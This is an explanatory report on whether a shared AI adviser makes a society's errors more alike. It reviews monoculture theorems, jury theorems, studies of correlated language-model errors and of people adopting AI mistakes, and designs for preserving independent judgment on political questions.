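However, to pass the test, the general AI has to help at every level of separation in a given range and for every pattern of use, so failing doesn't mean that it usually does harm. The model is also a better fit for an AI that summarizes public opinion than for one that checks facts, because its AI draws only on what people believe. A real language model can look up census figures that neither Ruth nor Carl has seen.

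### Monoculture in hiring

In a monoculture, many decisions rest on one system or on systems that make similar mistakes. The best-known mathematical treatment, Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

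Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally choose even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it. The proof makes two assumptions:

1. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice. A fresh opinion is therefore worth more than going further down the same list.
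2. The second firm does better if the first used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then left over.

A firm that adopts the algorithm considers its own gain but not the worse choice it leaves the other firm. This harm can occur even when the algorithm works properly under ordinary conditions.

This result applies only partly to beliefs, because only one firm can hire the best candidate, while Ruth and Carl can both believe the right answer. But as with the firms, each person may have a good reason to use the most accurate source available, and nobody takes into account that society loses an independent opinion when they do.

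The possible damage in hiring is limited if every ranking is more likely to put the better of two candidates first than second. Under that condition, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved for a more general version of the model that firms acting in their own interest hire candidates worth, in total, at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. If a ranking can violate the condition without limit, the damage has no limit either. A source with a strong systematic bias might violate it.

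Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think, although Raghavan co-wrote the original theorem. They make three points about accuracy:

- Human evaluators don't make independent errors. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates.
- A firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm has overlooked.
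- A single algorithm could combine many independent assessments. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates did best. Separate estimates came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure that combining so many assessments is feasible. Their point about profit also seems weaker in politics. A firm that finds an overlooked candidate gets a better employee, but a voter who checks a figure that everybody accepts gains almost nothing.

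The objection they find most compelling is that a monoculture may stop people from exploring. They simulated people choosing between two options with unknown payoffs, where each person picks whichever has done better so far. If everyone shares information, a few unlucky early results can put everybody off the better option, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The simulated society identified the better option more often when it was divided into groups that didn't share information. A false belief that both sides got from the same AI could persist in a similar way, since neither would have a reason to investigate it.

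### Majority votes with a shared adviser

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the first theorem about the accuracy of majority votes. It assumes that one of two answers is correct and that each voter independently has the same chance, above 50%, of choosing it. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

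Now suppose each voter sometimes copies an AI instead. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, report that a very large group is still almost certain to be right only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is each voter's own chance of being right. If voters are right 60% of the time, the probability of copying must be below one in six.

Suppose these voters copy the AI 20% of the time. When the AI is wrong, a voter can be right only by not copying it and judging correctly on their own, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. This is less than half, so a large electorate will almost certainly get the answer wrong. When the AI is right, the electorate is right too, so the majority is as reliable as the AI.

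As in the example with two biased groups, individual judgments improve but the combined judgment gets worse. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, but the accuracy of a very large electorate falls from nearly 100% to 90%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that Condorcet's conclusion that large electorates are nearly infallible is wrong in almost every real case, because voters share evidence and the evidence is sometimes misleading. They prove a more modest theorem, which assumes that voters are independent given their shared circumstances, and that these circumstances help voters more often than they mislead. Under these assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable, but they don't approach certainty.

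The AI looks better when the available evidence misleads most voters on some questions. Suppose the evidence points most voters toward the right answer on 85% of questions and misleads most of them on the rest. A very large electorate voting on that evidence would be right 85% of the time. If voters followed the AI closely enough for it to decide every vote, they would be right as often as the AI, which is 90% of the time in this example.

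### Partisans already make the same mistakes

The losses in these models depend on how much independence people had before they used the AI, which may have been very little on political questions. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, argue that people mostly form their political beliefs as members of families and groups, rather than by reasoning on their own. If so, a million people on the same side were not a million independent sources even before they used the AI.

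In the two-group example, shared bias accounts for 400 of the 500 points of squared error on each side. If the direction of that bias varies from one question to the next, the correlation between two people's errors within a side is 0.8. Even a very large side is then equivalent to only 1.25 independent sources. After everyone moves halfway toward the AI, that number falls only to 1.2, because people on the same side already got their beliefs from the same places and had little independence to lose.

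The relationship between the two sides' errors matters more. In the table, each side is still wrong by 20 points, but not always in opposite directions. An individual's squared error falls from 500 to 150 in every row.

| How the sides' errors are related | Squared error of the population's average without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always in opposite directions | 0 | 25 |
| In opposite directions half the time | 200 | 75 |
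| Always in the same direction | 400 | 125 |

The AI makes the average worse only in the first row. With these numbers, the AI would do harm overall only if the sides' errors canceled out on more than about 92% of questions. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) similarly notes that some kinds of negative correlation between votes can make a majority more reliable.

Partisan errors often point in opposite directions, as with notes that favor one side, but they are unlikely to be equal and opposite on more than nine questions in ten. Both sides can misjudge a statistic that neither has looked up, or believe the same early report about a shooting. The reply that partisans already share their errors is therefore strong when applied to averages.

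This reply is weaker against the problem of losing disagreement as a warning of error. Opposite errors are the most likely to start an argument, which might lead someone to check the facts. When the AI halves the gap between the sides, it also makes that argument less likely.

The reply also assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to people's own, but a model trained on what people write may share their biases. Suppose both sides share a bias of 10 points, and the AI has the same bias in addition to its other errors. If everyone moves halfway toward the AI's answers, the two sides end up closer together, but they keep all of the shared bias, and the squared error of the population's average rises from 100 to 125.

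## Do AI systems make the same mistakes, and do people adopt them?

AI systems from different companies often make the same mistakes, and people often adopt an AI's mistakes when they can't check its answers. Large comparisons of models show the overlap, though researchers dispute how much of it occurs because the models are similar and how much because the questions are hard. Experiments show that individuals adopt an AI's wrong answers, but the evidence on how this affects a group's combined judgment is limited and mixed. No study appears to have measured whether Republicans' and Democrats' mistakes become more alike when both consult the same AI.

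### How often models give the same wrong answer

If Ruth and Carl use chatbots from different companies, they may still end up with the same false belief. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

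| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both answered a question wrong on the Helm benchmark, they gave different answers 40% of the time, compared with 67% expected from random guessing. A user who saw two different answers would know that at least one was wrong. When a claim is either true or false, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the user would get no such warning.

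Models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company, were similar in size, or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer had no publicly known connection, yet they gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a user who switches brands may sometimes get a very similar model.

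Shared mistakes also make it harder to check one AI with another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. X's Community Writer, which uses several models to filter notes that another model drafts, could have the same weakness.

But accuracy can matter more than variety. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of several companies. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the lost variety.

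These comparisons don't show whether people's mistakes overlap less than models' do. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compared 18 language models with human participants, using a measure of overlap that is 0 when errors are unrelated and can reach 1. It averaged 0.855 among the models and 0.387 among the people. Pooling answers therefore helped people more, raising their score from 0.55 to 0.611, though the models still scored higher after pooling, rising from 0.61 to 0.652.

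### Are three models worth more than one?

A test on real events is more useful than exam questions, which aren't much like political disputes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, so Spiro could calculate each model's error as its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

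The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three models together are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro puts it at about 1.3, which is the most the formula allows for any number of such models.)

All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and some of the outcomes may have been in their training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models had answered them correctly and with near certainty. Leaving those questions out raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

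A bigger problem is that models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models share no information or bias. Two forecasters who know nothing might independently guess close to 50% on every question, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If half the answers are yes, both forecasters will be about 50 points too low on those questions and about 50 points too high on the others, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.96.

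The figure of 1.2 still gives a fair idea of how little a user would gain by averaging the three models. Spiro would need to do the same calculation for human forecasters on the same questions to show that the models are unusually alike, but the paper's comparison, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, comes from earlier research.

The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They may have picked up some of their biases from people. Spiro compared average errors across five topics and found that the models' errors followed much the same pattern as those of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87). Five topics are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the worry that consulting an AI would leave people's shared biases intact.

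### Similar models or hard questions?

Two models can fail on the same questions because the questions are hard. Suppose each model gets 10% of 50 easy questions wrong and 50% of 50 hard ones, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Each is wrong on 30 of the 100 questions, and both are wrong on 13 on average, almost all of them hard. Someone who knew only that each model got 30 wrong would expect both to be wrong on 9, which is 30% of 30.

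In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard data. (Garg also worked on the original study.) Most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared once they accounted for the difficulty of each question. Some remained on Hugging Face, where models seemed to cluster by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at.

This doesn't prove that the Helm models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails a question because they all learned the same false claim, the method rates the question as hard. It can therefore miss similarity that the whole group shares. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared unrelated, and their similarity showed up only as the researchers added models from other companies.

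Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing baselines for theoretical reasons, testing a varied set of models, and checking whether the result holds under several reasonable baselines.

If Ruth's and Carl's chatbots both get a claim wrong, neither will correct the other, whatever caused the shared error. But the cause affects the remedy, because using more varied models won't help much with a question that is hard for all of them. The most useful baseline for judging whether AI makes a society's mistakes more alike is what people would have believed without AI.

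In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) compared 50 models on six prediction tasks. They found real similarity between the models, but the models rarely all rejected the same person. Rewording the prompt made even a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, about 20% of applicants got no interview at any of 20 firms, even though the firms used different models. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Not all of these rejections were necessarily mistakes, since each firm interviewed only a quarter of the applicants and some of the rest may have been wrong for the job. On X, Grok and Perplexity reach opposite verdicts on about one in seven of the posts they have both checked, so rival systems don't always make the same mistakes.

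### Similar answers to open questions

Questions of value may have no wrong answers, but chatbots could still give everyone the same few ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that each had many acceptable answers, put 100 of them to more than 70 models, and gathered 50 answers per request from each model. It then used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning.

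When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver.

These scores need a human comparison too. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers about time will have something in common. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs aren't a matched baseline. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found the models' responses much more alike than the people's.

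Neither study shows that chatbots narrow people's political values. Creative writing made up 58% of the requests in Jiang and colleagues' collection, and a chatbot that always compares time to a river might still give a wide range of arguments about immigration. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) is a little closer to politics because it concerns which parts of a text are important. Models agreed with each other about this more than human readers did. So if several AI systems summarized the same debate, they might all leave out a point that some readers consider essential.

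Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each answer in a large set. Models' judgments matched people's less well when the people disagreed with one another, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. This could be a problem for AI mediators and for the filters that choose Community Notes, since both predict what people will approve of and are most useful when people disagree.

### Do people adopt an AI's mistakes?

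*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that people adopt an AI's mistakes about politics. In the study, 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and half favored each party. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw fact-checks by humans or by ChatGPT 3.5, or could choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

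ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, identifying 3 as true, calling 4 false and giving uncertain answers on 13. The four wrong answers reduced the share of people who believed those headlines by 12.75 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines that got uncertain answers rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because people took the uncertainty as a sign that the headlines might be true.

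Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make people significantly better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks helped considerably. The results were similar whether or not a headline favored a participant's own party. This suggests people on both sides might adopt the same mistake, though the researchers didn't directly compare the two parties' errors.

Current systems that can search the web should make fewer mistakes about the news than ChatGPT 3.5 did. But people may be no better at noticing the remaining mistakes, since participants readily accepted wrong verdicts in the 2026 experiments with left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots.

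A study of general knowledge shows how adopting AI advice can harm a group even when it doesn't harm individuals. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), 410 people answered questions and then saw advice that supposedly came from a language model. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was no more accurate than the new participants' own answers. People switched in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, but their accuracy stayed at about 63%.

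Suppose everyone had received the same advice on each question. In the copying model from the previous section, a copying rate of 58% produces a correlation of 0.58², or 0.34, between people's answers. Even a very large crowd would then provide only about as much information as three independent people, although each person would be as accurate as before.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore an AI that keeps getting things wrong. In four experiments, each participant discussed five questions with an adviser, on subjects such as physics and probability. The researchers varied how often the adviser had argued for the right answer. The table shows how often AI advisers persuaded people.

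| AI's record | Participants learned the right answers | Participants got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people didn't learn to distrust the AI that was always wrong. (Jones and colleagues treat the two figures in the last column as equal, so they don't conclude that people preferred bad advice.) People rarely get such feedback in politics. If a chatbot gives Carl the wrong immigration figure, he probably won't find out the next day.

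These results may exaggerate how easily people would change a political belief. The questions were hard, and the researchers chose them partly because people weren't confident about the answers. Someone with a strong opinion about immigration would probably resist more. But in the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, people trusted the AI advisers more (83% against 65%), so a wrong answer from a chatbot may spread more easily than the same answer from a neighbor.

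People can also misuse an AI's answer by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Ruth reads a mistaken news report, and her chatbot bases its answer on that report. She may treat the answer as independent confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make people who miss this overlap less accurate. Some distrust of the AI can partly compensate by reducing the weight they give the repeated evidence.

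### What happens to the group's judgment?

A few experiments have given many people access to the same AI and measured how accurate they were as a group. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in a given month. Some used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to forecast well. Others used the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

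One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, seems to have confused many participants. The table excludes results from that question, and lower numbers mean smaller errors.

| AI assistant | Average individual error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good instructions | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased instructions | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The biased assistant made individuals more accurate but made the group's median forecast nearly twice as bad. The same thing happened in the invented example of two biased groups. The good assistant improved both the individual forecasts and the group's median.

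However, Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave out the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data. With all six questions included, the group with the biased assistant had the most accurate median. The researchers conclude that the effect on groups is unclear, and six questions are too few to settle it.

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in the opposite direction in medicine. It reports two experiments at a Chinese hospital with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading lung scans. In the first, 336 of them judged whether each of 30 scans showed cancer. Some had help from an AI during training, some while judging the scans, some at both stages and some not at all. The AI, which wasn't a language model, marked suspicious areas and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

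The researchers then calculated how accurate committees of three trainees would be if they decided by majority vote. They compared this with how accurate the same committees would be if their members' errors were independent.

| When trainees had the AI | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
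| Judging the scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without the AI, shared mistakes lowered the committees' performance by about 5 percentage points. When trainees used the AI while judging scans, the loss fell to about 2 points. Using the same AI had made their errors less alike, probably because beginners tend to misread the same scans and the AI corrected many of those mistakes. When trainees had the AI's help only during training, the loss rose slightly, to 6.4 points, which suggests that they had learned some of the same wrong lessons.

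The trainees also didn't simply copy the AI. Those who used it while judging scans disagreed with it about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong, but less than a quarter of the time when it was right. Committees whose members had used it at both stages were more accurate than the AI.

This is the best evidence that a shared AI needn't make a group's judgments worse. It supports the argument that a shared source does little damage when people already make the same mistakes. But the trainees could examine each scan, and they knew the AI was sometimes wrong. Ruth and Carl can't inspect a distant battlefield or count the country's immigrants, so they would find it harder to tell when to overrule a chatbot. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also finds that combining human and AI judgments made independently is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

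Spiro looked for signs outside experiments that AI had influenced forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the start of that month and the following February, the forecasters' combined predictions moved toward the language models' later answers. But they also moved toward the truth, as expected when news comes in. After Spiro adjusted for this, the forecasters had moved an estimated 2.3% of the way toward the models' answers, with a plausible range of −2.7% to 7.3%.

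This null result is weak evidence that people don't adopt AI errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Few forecasters may have been using ChatGPT so soon after its launch, and the models in Spiro's comparison came out later. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than those models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

None of these studies of group judgment compared opposing political groups. DeVerna and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because Democrats and Republicans judged the same headlines with and without the same AI's verdicts. Researchers could use its data to check whether the parties' errors became more alike, but ChatGPT wrongly called only four true headlines false. A better test would need hundreds of disputed claims, including many that the AI gets wrong, and would measure how often both parties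 are wrong about the same claim, first without the AI and then with it.

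## Which designs favour agreement over shared error?

Nobody has yet shown that a design can keep the agreement a shared AI produces while removing the mistakes its users share. Several designs either increase agreement or reduce shared mistakes, but some of them make the other problem worse. The largest test on people from opposing sides used balanced answers to questions of value and measured approval, not accuracy.

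### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If Ruth and Carl each write down their answers before they ask an AI, those answers can't contain its mistakes. Somebody can then compare or combine them, even if Ruth and Carl later change their minds. In the example of two biased groups, the earlier answers would still average to the right number, and the gap between the sides would still show that the question needed checking.

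*Beyond AI advice* compares two methods of combining people with an AI. In the first, which is the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice before deciding. In the second, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, another person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers calculated how both methods would have performed on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. The second method was more accurate in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

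They did better because people used advice badly. When the AI disagreed with them, people rejected 80% of its wrong advice but accepted only 34% of its right advice. The AI was right 77% of the time, so their reluctance to change their answers led to more errors than it prevented.

But when the AI is wrong, separate judgments do worse than ordinary advice, by about 12 points. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the AI is right, the procedure fails only if both people are wrong, so it is right 91% of the time. When the AI is wrong, the procedure succeeds only if both people are right, which happens 49% of the time. Overall it is right about 83% of the time, more often than either person or the AI alone. But on the questions the AI gets wrong, one person deciding alone would do better, being right 70% of the time.

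A further problem is that the procedure leaves the AI to decide any claim that divides the parties cleanly. If Ruth believes the claim and Carl doesn't, one of them must agree with the AI, so the result always matches the AI's verdict. For political questions, it might be better to publish the disagreement than to resolve it.

Recording a judgment also doesn't stop people from moving away from it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates on their own and then with an AI's recommendation. On average, they moved about halfway toward the recommendation, whether or not this improved their estimates. The example of two biased groups gives the AI the same weight.

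An early record would also preserve people's willingness to admit that they don't know. In the first two studies of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. Participants who could ask an AI almost never declined. The effect persisted when participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. If a thousand people had no view before they asked the AI, their agreement afterward adds no evidence beyond the AI's own.

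The main drawback is the extra effort. The alternative procedure needs a second person for a fifth to half of all questions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less, and they mostly helped those who enjoy thinking hard. A political chatbot that required users to answer first might lose them to one that didn't.

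None of these studies measured whether judging first makes Republicans' and Democrats' mistakes less alike. Researchers could start with the one dataset of the ten that comes from the experiment with political headlines and ChatGPT 3.5.

### Tying answers to evidence people can see

A truth constraint doesn't help when the AI is mistaken. A stricter rule would require it to base each answer on evidence that people have checked and the reader can open.

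DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models assigned each claim one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". For each label, the researchers combined how often the model was right when it used the label with how many of the claims PolitiFact had given that label the model identified. They then averaged the six results into a score where 1 is perfect.

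| What the model could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Only what it had learned in training | Roughly 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Built-in reasoning | 0.06 higher on average |
| Web search | 0.35 and 0.50 higher for two OpenAI models, lower for Google's |
| Summaries of PolitiFact's articles | Up to 0.90 |

The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because the models were mostly looking up the answers the researchers graded them on. Each summary came with PolitiFact's verdict, and the retrieval system found the summary for the exact claim at least 96% of the time. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a plain-language account of the study, reports an average improvement of 233% without mentioning this.

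The study still shows that models can follow a good reference, but that ordinary web search doesn't reliably find one. Without the summaries, OpenAI's two search models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in fewer than half of their answers. All 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may search better.

Curated evidence has drawbacks too. People have to write the fact-checks, so none exist yet for news that has just broken. Relying on a single database can also create shared error, because if PolitiFact gets a claim wrong, a chatbot that follows it perfectly will pass the mistake on to both sides.

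Carl might also reject accurate evidence because of its source's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues found that almost all the sources OpenAI's models cited were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but that they leaned left, even when PolitiFact was excluded.

He and colleagues came closest to testing how visible evidence affects opposing groups. Their left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots had to cite at least three sources, each marked blue or red on screen to show its political leaning. The citations didn't stop people from believing wrong verdicts, perhaps because few readers open a source that seems to settle the matter.

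Some of the gap between the sides also remained. After using the chatbots, conservatives still had less trust than liberals in true headlines that had needed a fact-check. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites such as Snopes may partly explain this. A database that drew on several fact-checkers, including some that conservatives trust, might reduce this distrust and the dependence on one organization.

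### Consulting several systems

Disagreement among AI systems can expose a mistake. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people use advice from AI models in experiments with 348 participants in Japan. Participants predicted people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices, saw advice from one, three or five simple AI models, and then answered again. Each model was right in exactly 70% of cases, but the models differed in which cases they got wrong.

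Three advisers did better than a single adviser on two of the three tasks, by 3 or 4 percentage points. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

How much the advisers agreed mattered more. The table shows how often people kept a correct answer when most of a panel of three contradicted it.

| Task | All three AIs were wrong | Two were wrong, one dissented |
|---|---|---|
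| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

These people had all recorded their own judgment first, but a unanimous panel still persuaded most of them to abandon a correct answer. A single dissenting AI prevented many of these switches. But dissent also made people less likely to accept a majority that was right. On the income task, their acceptance rate fell from 90% to 46%.

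Panels of real chatbots would probably be unanimous and wrong more often than these models were, because chatbots' mistakes overlap.

Developers could try to train systems whose mistakes overlap less. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes this approach mathematically for models that sort cases into two classes, focusing on the probability that every model gets the same case wrong.

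Suppose a training method has a 10% chance of producing a model that gets a particular case wrong, depending on the training examples. If three models learn from independent sets of examples, the chance that all three get the case wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With three copies of one model, that chance stays at 10%. If the total amount of data is fixed, however, each independent model learns from only a third of it and will probably be less accurate.

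Developers can also train several models on the same data, with different random choices each time. Cohen and colleagues prove that this helps when the mistakes come from those random choices. It does little when the mistakes come from the data.

No training method can make up for information missing from the shared data. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, and the data contain 1,000 examples. The chance that the data include no one from that group is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, every model may fail on the group. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls below 1%.

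The paper contains no tests on language models, and political text is a harder case than its theory covers. A false report may appear on a thousand websites, so splitting the text in half would leave copies in both halves. In the paper's basic setting, every training example comes with the correct answer, which isn't true of text from the internet.

### When each side picks its own system

Offering people several systems lets each side choose the one it likes. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Political identity predicted people's choices even when they earned money for accurate answers. Of all participants, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before.

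Companies also use feedback from users to train their models, which could push the systems further apart. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies gave different answers to 12%, 21% or 41% of the questions, depending on the model.

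This was a stress test, not an estimate of how divided AI audiences are today. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions. Some of those differences may be random, although the answers moved in the expected political direction in every run of the main test.

Mixing the two audiences' feedback almost removed the difference. In a smaller experiment, run once on one small model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience. They disagreed on 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and on 3.8% when all of it did.

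But two models that learn from the same people are less useful as a second opinion on each other. Developers might avoid this by pooling feedback on political questions while giving each model different evidence about facts. Or a website could show everyone the same panel of models, including their disagreements, so that Ruth can't consult only the one she likes. Both ideas are guesses, and with the second, people would still face pressure to agree when the panel was unanimous.

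### One answer on facts, several on values

When people disagree about values, an AI that gives everyone a single answer narrows the debate without making anyone more accurate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes that a model could instead give the whole range of reasonable answers. It calls this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of views a society treats as acceptable. The paper acknowledges that the range of reasonable answers is hard to define.

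In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputes, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Each participant gave a position on four issues and rated one AI answer about each. Some answers were a model's defaults. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote others that either took one side or gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about the trade-offs. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

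| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

To find the most neutral answer, Stray and colleagues first discard any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they pick the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Grok's default answers had almost no gap on average, but the balanced answers pleased both sides more. By this definition, the balanced answer was the most neutral on 60% of the issues.

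People's approval of the balanced answer was, on average, less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on police funding. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one participant who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

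This result is encouraging for a shared intermediary because people who disagreed about an issue approved of the same text about it. But participants read only one answer per issue, and the study didn't measure whether they learned anything or felt warmer toward their opponents.

Two paragraphs can also leave out a third position, while a longer list can include views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures these faults separately. Coverage is the share of people's actual views that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people support or find defensible. If people hold five views on asylum, and a chatbot lists four of them and four it made up, its coverage is 80% and its validity is 50%.

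An answer that covers more views can seem less neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that models with better coverage tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. A position that few people hold may deserve a place in the answer but still annoy most readers.

### Who decides what is settled?

Giving both sides of a factual question can mislead people. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) found that older versions of Grok gave both sides on conspiracy theories, which made the theories seem more credible.

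*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes rules that senior experts developed to prevent such mistakes. The first step is to classify the question, for example as purely factual, as containing a false premise, or as asking what someone should do. Each type has its own standard. The answer should correct a false premise and give a balanced account of a "should" question. It should never treat a weak claim as equal to a well-supported one.

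If a system classifies "Do immigrants raise crime?" as a factual question, it gives Ruth and Carl one answer, but if it classifies the question as a matter of opinion, it gives them two. Whoever writes the classification rules can therefore decide whether the system treats a debate as settled or open.

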